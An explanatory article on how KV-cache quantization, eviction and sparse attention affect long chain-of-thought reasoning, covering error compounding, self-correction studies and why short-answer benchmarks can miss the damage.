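# Evaluating long chain-of-thought generation when few long-output benchmarks exist

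## What is being compared, and what makes long outputs different

Evaluating long chain-of-thought generation means testing whether a language model still reasons correctly when it writes thousands of words before it answers. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that comes before the final answer, and since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write a great deal of it. Because long outputs take memory and time, engineers keep proposing more efficient ways to run the same model. They usually claim that the change is "nearly lossless", and that claim needs to be tested on long reasoning.

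One such offer came from Google Research. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026) reported compressing a model's working memory to 3 bits per number with "zero accuracy loss". Its tests were LongBench, Needle In A Haystack, RULER and two similar benchmarks, which give the model a long text and mostly require a short reply. In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tried several variants of the method in vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and included tests that require long outputs. The two variants with 3-bit keys (explained below) lost about 20 points on reasoning tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. A simpler 8-bit format kept more than 98% of the unmodified model's accuracy.

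These results do not directly contradict each other, since the models and implementations differed. Output length does not explain everything either, because one of the 3-bit variants also fell from 45.8 to 31.2 on a hard retrieval test with very long prompts. But a reader who saw only the first set of scores would not have expected the results on the reasoning tests. Pooled figures can also hide losses on long outputs. NVIDIA's *Optimizing Inference for Long Context and Large Batch Sizes with NVFP4* reports a loss of less than 1% from a 4-bit format across programming, general knowledge and long-prompt tests, only some of which need a long output.

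### How a model reads a prompt and writes an output

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In *Shifting Long-Context LLMs Research from Input to Output*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimate that 4,000 tokens is about 2,600 words.

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decoding, it writes the output one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Decoding produces both the chain of thought and the final answer in the same way.

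The model itself is a stack of layers, and in most models each layer contains an attention step, which lets the current token draw on earlier ones. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the current query with all the keys so far, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. In the notation of Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *KVTuner*, a method for compressing this machinery, the step for token *i* is

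a_i = softmax(q_i Kᵀ / √D)

o_i = a_i V

where K and V hold the keys and values of all tokens up to *i*, D is the length of the vectors, a_i is the list of weights and o_i is the output of the step. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same from one step to the next, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. That store is the KV cache. Prefill fills it with entries for the prompt, and every decoded token adds one more.

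The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the size of a standard cache as 2 × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number, for each layer and each token. (The 2 stands for the key and the value; heads are parallel copies of the attention step.) The model Qwen3 8B has 36 layers with 8 KV heads of dimension 128, and at 16 bits every number takes 2 bytes. That makes 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB, per token. Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem of 200 tokens:

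| Output tokens so far | Tokens in the cache | Cache at 16 bits | Cache at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 28 MiB | 7 MiB |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 169 MiB | 42 MiB |
| 4,000 | 4,200 | 591 MiB | 148 MiB |
| 12,500 | 12,700 | 1,786 MiB | 446 MiB |

By the last row, the prompt makes up less than 2% of the cache, so almost all the text the model attends to is its own output.

Cache memory matters because a server can share one copy of the model among many users but needs a separate cache for each request. On Qwen3 8B, the caches for eight sequences of 32,768 tokens take about 36 GiB. The cache also affects speed because each decoding step has to read a large part of it, as Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues point out in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*. The size of these problems depends on the model. Qwen3-Next adds only 24 KiB per token and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 9.6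 KiB, by Sebastian Raschka's count, because their designers changed the attention layers to store less.

### Rounding the cache, deleting from it, reading less of it

KV cache quantization stores the cache with fewer bits per number. The basic version is round-to-nearest, which Li and colleagues write as

Q(X) = round((X − z) / s)

X̂ = Q(X) · s + z

Here X is a group of numbers, z is the smallest of them, and the step size s is (max(X) − min(X)) / (2^B − 1) for B bits. The software stores the whole numbers Q(X) with z and s. When the model reads the cache, the software uses the second line to convert them back into X̂, an approximation of X.

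For a row of five numbers running from −1 to 2, 4 bits give 16 levels with a step of 3/15 = 0.2, and 2 bits give four levels with a step of 3/3 = 1.

| Original | 4-bit code | Recovered | 2-bit code | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| −0.35 | 3 | −0.40 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.12 | 6 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.64 | 8 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2.00 | 15 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.00 |

At 4 bits, every number is recovered with an error below 0.1. At 2 bits, a negative and a positive number both become zero, and 0.64 grows by more than half. A single large value makes these errors much worse. If the last entry were 8 instead of 2, the 2-bit step would be 3, and the first three numbers would all be rounded to −1.

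So it matters which numbers share a group. KIVI, a quantization method included in most comparisons, groups the keys by channel (the same position in the vector, across many tokens) and the values by token, because large numbers in the keys tend to occur in particular channels. With keys grouped by channel, Li and colleagues measured an average relative key error of about 0.5% at 8 bits, 8% at 4 bits and 40% at 2 bits. They took the cache from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20 grade-school word problems and rounded it afterwards, so no error could affect later steps.

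Keys and values can also have different precision. K4V2 means 4-bit keys and 2-bit values, K2V4 means the reverse, and the two take up the same memory. On the same model and problems, but with both keys and values in per-token groups, Li and colleagues found a relative error in the attention output of 0.45 for K4V2 and 0.89 for K2V4. Errors in the keys usually do more harm than errors in the values because they change which tokens the model attends to.

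Two other families of methods leave the precision unchanged. KV cache eviction deletes the entries that some rule scores as least useful, and the model cannot recover them if they matter later. Sparse attention reads only a selected part of the cache at each step. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) reports that methods such as Quest keep the full cache in memory, so the saving is in reading and computation. In evaluation, all of these methods count as perturbations, which are small changes to the model's computation, and the unmodified model is the baseline.

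### Prompt, output and graded answer

People use "long" for three different things here: the prompt, the output that the model generates, and the answer that the test grades.

| Task | Prompt | Generated output | Graded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one planted sentence in a large document | Very long | Short | Short |
| Multiple choice, answered directly | Short | One letter | One letter |
| Competition mathematics with reasoning | Short | Thousands of tokens | One number |
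| Write a long report or story | Short | Thousands of words | The whole text |

Most of the difficulties in evaluating long reasoning come from the third row. Problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are a paragraph long and have whole-number answers of at most three digits. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B, with an uncompressed cache, wrote an average of 12,477 tokens per problem on the 2024 set. Final-answer accuracy, the share of problems whose last stated answer is correct, is computed from only a few characters at the end of each output.

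The output length on a test also depends on the model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems, Qwen3-4B wrote 3,857 tokens on average, while a reasoning version of Phi-4-14B wrote 2,839. An older model that goes straight to a worked solution may need far fewer tokens than either. Anyone who relies on a test for its long outputs therefore has to measure their length on the model being evaluated.

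The phrase "long context" does not distinguish long prompts from long outputs, because a model's context holds both. Wu and colleagues counted 104 papers on long-context tasks at the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2024, and only two were specifically about generating long output. *LongFlow* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes most cache methods as designed for long input and short output. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) found that most evaluations of cache compression had used long-prompt benchmarks or broad mixed suites rather than tasks where the output takes up most of the memory.

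A long prompt is not a simple substitute for an output of the same length. During prefill, rounding errors can disturb the model's internal numbers and the cache it builds, but they cannot change the prompt. During decoding, they can change which token comes next, and every later step then starts from the altered text. *Mix-Quant* (2026), which proposes using low precision only in prefill, relies on this difference.

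### The gap that KVTuner's developers ran into

Li and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025. Their method searches for a suitable precision for each layer, and they call the resulting inference "nearly lossless" in their paper's title. They tested it with lm-evaluation-harness, a standard open-source suite that runs models on many benchmarks, using GSM8K (grade-school word problems) for mathematics and GPQA (graduate-level questions) for science. In an appendix, they noted the suite's "limited long output mathematical reasoning datasets" and called the evaluation of long generation "an open question".

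Li and colleagues' workaround shows how easily prompt length and output length get mixed up. To imitate the long reasoning of a model like o1, they placed 4, 8 or 16 worked GSM8K solutions before the question, formatted as earlier turns of a conversation. This gives the model a lot of reasoning to attend to, but it lengthens the prompt, and the model still only has to write a solution to a grade-school math problem. They also quantized the cache during both prefill and decoding to amplify the differences between methods.

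The remark about datasets described one suite at one time, and it is now slightly out of date. Muller and colleagues and Kurtić and colleagues both tested models that reason at length on AIME problems, MATH-500 and programming tasks. The other half of the remark is less dated, because even with a few long-output tests available, it is still unclear how many problems a fair comparison needs, or what to do when final answers agree but the reasoning behind them differs.

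### Which comparisons are meant

The main comparison is between two ways of running the same model. Often this means comparing a baseline with a more efficient method to see whether the method makes the output worse. Someone choosing what to deploy is more likely to be comparing two efficient methods, and then both have to use the same amount of memory or the result means little. The advertised number of bits is a poor guide to actual memory use. Muller and colleagues list KIVI's 2-bit setting at 2.3 bits per number, since the scales and offsets need storing too. They list TurboQuant with 3-bit keys and values, as vLLM runs it on Qwen3-4B, at 4.6 bits. Most of that excess probably comes from vLLM keeping the first and last two layers at full precision. A method that uses less memory is also not necessarily faster. In tests by Kurtić and colleagues, the TurboQuant variants averaged between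 66% and 80% of the baseline's throughput.

Running one model in two ways lets evaluators keep everything else fixed, including the weights, the problems, the wording of the prompt and the output cap (the maximum number of tokens the model may write). Any remaining difference comes from the perturbation or from chance. Chance matters because evaluators of reasoning models commonly sample each token at random according to its probability, so even the baseline gives a different text on every run. On AIME 2024, over three runs each with Qwen3-4B, Muller and colleagues report 61.1% for the baseline, 60.0% for their own 2-bit method and 56.7% for QuaRot, another 2-bit method, with standard deviations of 3.1, 1.1 and 3.3 points respectively. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that either method harms the model, or that one method is better than the other.

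Much of the same procedure can be used to compare two different models, or two training recipes for one model, such as an ordinary recipe and one meant to shorten the reasoning. Final-answer accuracy and output length can be measured in the same way, though the developers may have intended a difference in length. Token-by-token comparison is not suitable because neither model's output is a reference for the other.

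## How small errors grow over a long output

A model with a compressed KV cache uses slightly wrong keys and values at every decoding step. At most steps these errors don't change the text, because the most likely next token stays the same. Over thousands of steps, however, they are bound to change some tokens, and a single changed token can make the answer wrong.

### From a rounding error to a different token

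Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, depends only on the differences between scores. An earlier token whose score exceeds another's by d gets e^d times the weight. Suppose two earlier tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and the rest are negligible. Their weights are 62% and 38%. If rounding the keys moves the scores to 1.6 and 1.9, the weights become 43% and 57%, and the layer now draws mainly on the wrong token. If the scores had been 8 and 2, the same errors would only have lowered the leading token's weight from 99.8% to 99.5%.

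Li and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. Attention heads that concentrate on a few tokens withstand low precision, while heads that spread their attention widely often do not. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, going from 8-bit to 4-bit keys multiplied the average error in the attention weights by 13.9, and going from 4 to 2 bits multiplied it by another 4.6.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer before, so they are already a little wrong before the software rounds them, and every later token consults them. Li and colleagues therefore describe the error as accumulating in two dimensions, over layers and over tokens. For layer *l* and token *i*, out of L layers, they write

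e(l, i) = f( errors at token i in layers 1 to l − 1; errors at tokens 1 to i − 1 in all L layers )

The formula lists what the error depends on but leaves f unspecified, so it does not predict how fast the error grows in a particular model, or whether it grows at all. The effect of quantization varies widely between models. With KIVI at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on grade-school problems barely changed (80.1% against 80.4%), while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 77.6% to 10.4%. The effect also varies between layers. In the Llama model, cutting the keys from 4 to 2 bits in one group of ten sensitive layers lowered accuracy from 67% to 49.5%.

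After the last layer, another softmax produces the probabilities for the next token, and small errors affect it in the same way. If one token has a 99% probability, a small error will almost certainly leave it on top, but if the top two are nearly tied, the error may change which one leads. If the software always picks the most likely token, a token flip happens when the error reverses the order of the top two. If it samples instead, any shift in the probabilities can change the draw, even with the same random numbers.

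Once a small error changes a generated token, the two runs differ in their text as well as their caches, so even restoring full precision would not bring back the original solution.

Li and colleagues give an example from Llama2-13B-chat, an older model. In a dance class of 20 students, 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The model has to work out what percentage of the class takes hip-hop. With a 16-bit cache, it finds 4 contemporary dancers and 4 jazz dancers, writes 20 − 4 − 4 = 12, and answers 60%. It reaches the same result with KIVI at 4 bits. With KIVI at 2 bits, it again finds the two groups of 4, but then writes 20 + 4 + 4 = 28 and answers 14%.

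Other flips came before the plus sign. The 2-bit run had already written "students who enrolled" where the baseline had "students enrolled", which did no harm. Just before the sum, it also wrote "the total number" where the baseline had "the number", and the word "total" may well have made a plus sign more likely. After the plus sign, the model continued consistently from the wrong text, adding correctly to get 28 and dividing that by 20. (It then made a separate error, since 28/20 is 140%.) It did not flag that a class of 20 cannot have 28 hip-hop dancers. This single hand-picked case shows how the mechanism works, but not how often it happens.

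### The simplest model of compounding

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the usual way to estimate how such errors add up. They assume that every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and that the model never corrects an error, so one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of getting through t steps is then p multiplied by itself t times:

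P(success after t steps) = p^t

To find the length H that the model reaches with success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. Now take a baseline that gets 99.9% of steps right and a compressed version that gets 99.8% right.

| Steps | p = 0.999 | p = 0.998 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 points |
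| 500 | 60.6% | 36.8% | 23.9 points |
| 2,000 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 11.7 points |

On a 10-step test, the baseline and the compressed version look nearly the same. At 500 steps, the baseline solves most of the problems and the compressed version little more than a third. The gap narrows again once both mostly fail, so an intermediate length separates them best. The baseline has even odds of success at 693 steps, and the compressed version at 347. When the step accuracy p is close to 1, this even-odds length is about 0.693 / (1 − p), so doubling the error rate halves it. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy let models complete much longer tasks. By the same formula, a small loss in step accuracy from compression greatly shortens the tasks a model can complete.

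The formula p^t does not specify what a step is. If a step is a token, Qwen3-4B's 61.1% on AIME 2024, at about 12,500 tokens per problem, would imply about one fatal error per 25,000 tokens. A small model that samples its tokens at random surely writes a poor one more often than that, so most poor tokens are probably not fatal.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build this into the model. They divide the n tokens of an output into k key tokens, where a mistake has consequences, and the rest:

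P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token, and e_non is close to zero. Suppose the model gets 0.5% of key tokens wrong. It then succeeds 60.6% of the time with 100 key tokens and 36.7% of the time with 200. If k, the number of key tokens, grows only with the square root of the output's length, the output has to become four times as long for the success rate to fall from 60.6% to 36.7%. If k stops growing at some point, extra length no longer lowers the success rate.

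The weak point is the assumption that k, the number of key tokens, grows more slowly than the output. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and have not fitted the model to data. The main measurement they cite is that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. But if key tokens are a fixed 9% of the output, success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. The distinction between key tokens and others still seems worth keeping, as "who" and the plus sign in the dance-class problem show.

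### Does the error rate stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that is easy at every step. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives a word, looks up the number, adds it to a running sum and replies with only the new sum. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Sinha and colleagues ran it on seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 sequences.

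All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate alone could explain this, but turn accuracy also fell as the turns went by. Turn accuracy counts a reply as correct if it follows from the model's own previous sum, even when that sum was wrong, so an old mistake does not count against later turns. The models had almost no trouble with lookup or addition alone. The difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the sum.

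Models might get worse over a long output because the context grows, whatever is in it, or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

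Larger models coped better with length. Given a history free of mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100. But mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a list full of wrong sums most likely continues with more wrong sums.

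Thinking models behaved differently. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before each reply, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for succeeding at a task, may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. Another possible cause is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn from scratch. In the traces they inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

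The second cause does not apply within a single chain of thought, where an error at token 2,000 is still in the context when the model reaches token 10,000. In the paper's closest test of this, Gemma3 models did self-condition when step-by-step reasoning written by a program was kept in the history. However, those models were not trained as thinking models, and Sinha and colleagues point out that it is hard to plant errors in reasoning without creating contradictions that confuse the result. Their results show that thinking cures self-conditioning between turns, but not that it does so in general.

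They also measured how many additions a model can do in one reply while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, none of the large non-thinking models they tested got past six. With one, Claude-4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176 (both are 2025 models). Under p^t, GPT-5's result corresponds to one fatal error in roughly 9,750 additions.

Asking the models to check their previous sum helped Gemma3 at first, until the extra text filled its context window. It did little for the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better, because the task needs only the last sum. A KV cache eviction method could therefore do well on this task but fail on a proof that needs a result from 5,000 tokens earlier. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's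 History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that correcting the history can also hurt. Tool-using agents recovered less often when the record showed a correct action but the wrong value remained in the environment.

### A later test that separates the errors

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran a related experiment on Qwen3-8B without thinking. The model processes 400 records one after another. For each it writes a counter, copies a code and adds two numbers, unless it has seen the code before, in which case it has to flag a duplicate. Serval scored each of these separately over 20 runs, and got different answers for each:

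| Component | Errors per step |
|---|---|
| Recognizing duplicates | 0.19% before step 200, 1.1% after |
| Copying the code and adding | Between 0.37% and 0.49% throughout |
| Counter | None in 8,000 steps |

Harder late steps can explain even the rise in the first row. Late in a run, there are more old records to confuse with new ones, and some duplicates lie 150 or 300 steps back. For duplicates only 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. An error rate can therefore rise without the model getting worse at steps of the same difficulty. This could easily happen in a long mathematical solution, where the last lines rely on results from far back.

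Serval also tampered with the counter, raising one past value by 10. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Each wrong count followed correctly from the one before, so turn accuracy as Sinha and colleagues define it would show only one error. One mistake can make everything after it wrong while the rate of new mistakes stays the same. When a reminder of the true count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

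The share of runs still free of error falls with length whether the error rate per step is constant or rising, so a plot of accuracy against length can't show which is happening. Telling them apart requires measuring the error rate at each step.

### Longer outputs from retrained models

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute a drop in small models' accuracy to accumulated errors. After training on 8,000 long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, most of the models wrote far longer outputs and solved fewer problems. To rule out gaps in mathematical knowledge, the researchers built a test of 400 random arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on it dropped by 30% as its average output grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens.

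In one example, the original 3B model correctly evaluates (14·21·38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60 as 11,440 in a few lines. The model trained on 8,000 examples writes more than 5,000 tokens. Along the way, it adds 50 to 11,250 and gets 11,290, which is 10 too low. It rechecks the step several times, makes the same mistake each time, marks the step as correct and answers 11,430.

This looks like error accumulation, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of length, because retraining also changed the model. The share of responses containing reflection rose from below 5% to about 75% in the Qwen models. Luo and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the style of long reasoning before they learned the reasoning itself. In the example, the model's check does not work, and the output is longer partly as a result.

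Results from further training also suggest that long outputs alone did not cause the loss. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from about 50% on three mathematics benchmarks to 45% after training on 8,000 examples, then rose to 66% after 32,000, when its outputs still averaged 4,000 tokens.

A cleaner comparison is between short and long answers from the same model to the same question. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers to each question from four reasoning models. The gap in accuracy between the shortest and longest answers was largest for Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B on competition mathematics. Its shortest answers averaged 7,083 tokens and were right 63.4% of the time, while its longest averaged 19,098 tokens and were right 28.9% of the time. Retraining cannot explain this gap, because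 the model is the same. But the result is still a correlation, and the errors could easily be causing the length, since a model that has made a mistake may keep writing because it is stuck. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions need longer reasoning.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The other assumption behind p^t, that the model never corrects an error, is false for reasoning models. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine such models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took 600 competition problems that every model had solved and cut each model's own chain of thought at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They then inserted a disruption, such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and had the model continue eight times. They counted a model as robust on a problem if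 at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

Most models recovered from disruptions to their reasoning nearly every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones. The strongest models recovered more than 99% of the time, even after five wrong steps with some of their own reasoning in between. Recovery typically began with an expression of doubt, often "Wait". About 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences.

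In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, the intervention that most consistently lowered accuracy added no errors. Another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, which removed the hedges and second thoughts. The reasoning model then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences, and was wrong more often. This matters for testing compression, because a perturbation might lower accuracy by making the model less likely to check its work, even if every earlier line is correct.

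Repairing errors also takes tokens. A false fact made QwQ-32B's chain about 18% longer and the smallest model's about 66% longer. This supports the reverse reading of the length correlation above, that errors make outputs longer.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that models readily identify an unhelpful thought when asked about it, but struggle to recover when the same thought appears in their own reasoning. Larger models were sometimes more easily distracted than smaller ones. In *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), small models lost 50–60% of their accuracy when the chain contained an arithmetic error, and larger models lost much less. Differences in the choice of problems and in how the text was inserted may explain some of the disagreement.

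Inserted errors are probably also easier to repair than natural ones. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that the models could already solve and took the wrong steps from a different model, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to occur where it is weak. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) studied natural failures. On a set of visual puzzles, thinking models recovered from only 23% of detected failures, though this was two to three times the rate of ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a logic test, ordinary models recovered more often than thinking models.

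Reconsidering an answer can also introduce errors. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), prompting models to think again raised accuracy in mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%, but while it corrected 50,574 wrong answers, it also made 23,500 right answers wrong. The models rarely changed direction unprompted, and doing so did not reliably help.

Repairing errors slows compounding but doesn't stop it. If the model repairs a share r of its errors, the rate of fatal errors falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). If both versions in the table above repair nine errors in ten, they succeed 95.1% and 90.5% of the time after 500 steps, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to less than 5. It reaches 24 points again after 5,000 steps.

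Compression can also lower r, because a model with a quantized cache has to find its mistakes using the same cache that may have caused them. If the compressed model makes no more errors than the baseline but repairs only eight in ten instead of nine, its rate of fatal errors doubles, just as if it had made twice as many errors. The experiment by von Recum and colleagues does not cover this case, because the models that had to recover ran without compression.

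## What short-answer tests miss

If compression harms a model through errors that build up over an output, a test that asks for only a single letter or name should miss much of that harm. Giving the same compressed model both short-answer and long-output tests would check this.

### The same model on both kinds of test

Li and colleagues ran several models on general-knowledge tests and on GSM8K, with the KV cache at different precisions. TriviaQA asks factual questions and expects a name or a short phrase. MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese) are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and RACE asks multiple-choice questions about a passage. GSM8K requires a worked solution, and the prompt included four worked examples. The table gives scores in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 2-bit keys and 4-bit values (K2V4) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with 2-bit keys and values, both using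 KIVI.

| Test | Llama, 16-bit | Llama, K2V4 | Mistral, 16-bit | Mistral, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51.6 | 47.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| RACE | 44.7 | 36.8 | 40.6 | 38.9 |
| MMLU | 68.0 | 46.3 | 59.1 | 45.7 |
| C-Eval | 53.9 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 7.7 |

Llama lost 4 points on TriviaQA and 65 on GSM8K. Mistral lost less than 2 points on TriviaQA and more than three quarters of its GSM8K score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with KIVI at 4 bits dropped even more unevenly, from 32.4% to 27.6% on TriviaQA and from 80.6% to 0.7% on GSM8K. Someone who tested only factual recall would think this Qwen model had gotten slightly worse, when it could solve almost none of the grade-school arithmetic problems.

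These losses are larger than in normal use because Li and colleagues made the test harsher by quantizing the cache during prefill as well as decoding. That is the most likely reason Llama with KIVI at 2 bits scores 4.3% on GSM8K in this experiment but 60.7% in another part of the same paper. Methods have also improved, and Muller and colleagues report nearly lossless results at 2.3 bits on much longer outputs. The table is useful for comparing the tests, but not for judging how much accuracy a model has to lose with a 2-bit cache.

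*KIVI* (2024) shows the same pattern. Plain 2-bit rounding of the whole cache lowered Llama-2-13B's score from 66.4% to 63.5% on CoQA, which asks for short answers about a passage, and lowered its GSM8K score from 22.7% to 12.2%. Deleting cache entries has a similar effect. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested six eviction methods and found that world knowledge and common sense held up much better than arithmetic. Performance on every type of task was stable while the model kept more than 40% of its cache. With less than 20%, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from about 75% to below 50%.

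### Short-answer tests that do detect the damage

MMLU is a short-answer test, and Llama's score on it fell by 22 points. The real loss is larger than that, because a model that guesses among four options already gets 25%. A fairer measure is the share of the above-chance score that survives:

share kept = (compressed score − chance) / (baseline score − chance)

Applied to the table above, it gives:

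| Test | Chance | Llama, K2V4 | Mistral, 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0% | 92% | 97% |
| RACE | 25% | 60% | 89% |
| MMLU | 25% | 49% | 61% |
| C-Eval | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| GSM8K | 0% | 15% | 23% |

C-Eval needs only one letter of output, yet both models lost nearly as much of their ability on it as on GSM8K. With milder compression (K4V2), the contrast between MMLU and GSM8K disappears. Llama kept 88% of its GSM8K score and 87% of its above-chance score on MMLU, but only 76% on C-Eval. Mistral lost nothing on GSM8K and 1.6 points on MMLU. TriviaQA is as much of an outlier as GSM8K, so the length of a test's answers does not reliably predict whether it shows the damage.

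At 8 bits, neither kind of test showed any damage. Llama's scores on TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K all stayed within 0.4 points of the baseline. A cruder 4-bit format cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores to zero on TriviaQA and almost to zero on GSM8K, so any test would have shown the damage. The choice of test matters most between these extremes, where a model is damaged but still works.

TriviaQA isn't always robust, either. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that rounding activations, the numbers that pass between the parts of a model, to 4 bits reduced all four models' accuracy on factual questions answered from memory, including TriviaQA, in every setting. One likely reason the effect differs from that of cache compression is that a model stores most of its factual knowledge in its weights. For a short question, a compressed cache leaves both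 the weights and their inputs fairly intact, whereas rounding the activations disturbs every step of recall.

### What else differs between the tests

Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests without having the model generate any text. The model reads the question once, and the software takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer. For this reason, *KIVI* calls tests such as MMLU "not ideal" for studying a compressed cache.

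A short-answer test can miss the effects of cache compression entirely. KIVI's original design uses exact keys and values while the model reads the prompt, and compresses them only for later steps. A score computed in one pass therefore never uses the compressed cache, and would equal the baseline's score at any number of bits. Li and colleagues saw MMLU fall because they compressed the cache during prefill, so the drop shows that the model had trouble reading the question, not continuing its own text. An unchanged MMLU score in a paper on cache compression is informative only if the test used the compressed cache.

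The tasks also differ in what they require. A trivia question needs one fact, and the right name may remain the most likely continuation despite moderate errors. In a word problem, the model must copy every number in the prompt exactly and choose every operation correctly. If low-precision keys make it misread numbers, it could fail in the first line of its solution, even if errors don't accumulate over the output.

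The four worked examples also lengthen the prompt, and in the harsher setup the model reads all of them through a compressed cache. Without examples, Llama at K2V4 kept 34% of its GSM8K score instead of 15%, though its baseline was also far lower, at 28.7%. Liu, Tang and colleagues found the opposite with eviction, where the model was more fragile with one example than with eight. When they cut the cache from 30% to 10% of its full size, accuracy fell from 50% to 5% with one example and from 75% to 50% with eight.

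A longer cache does not seem to be harmful in itself. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports an experiment that put 512 to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before harmful requests and measured the share of the model's refusals that changed with a 4-bit cache. For Mistral-7B, the share ranged from 1.5% to 13.8% with no trend with length, compared with 15.2% when no text was added. With only about 63 refusals at each length, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The model could also ignore the added text, which it can't do with its own reasoning.

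Finally, GSM8K solutions are short by current standards. The dance-class solution in the previous section took only a few sentences. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (2026) groups GSM8K with MMLU as a test of general performance. It tests reasoning on AIME and similar problems, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

Short solutions can also hide the effects of compression, because many quantization methods keep the most recent tokens at full precision, up to 128 of them in KIVI's main experiments. That window would cover most of a 150-token solution but only about 1% of a 12,000-token chain of thought. It makes a large difference on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B's score fell from 38.4% to 26.5% with plain 2-bit rounding but only to 36.0% with KIVI, which adds the window. A method could therefore do well on GSM8K largely because it hardly compressed the solution,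 and its score would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a long one.

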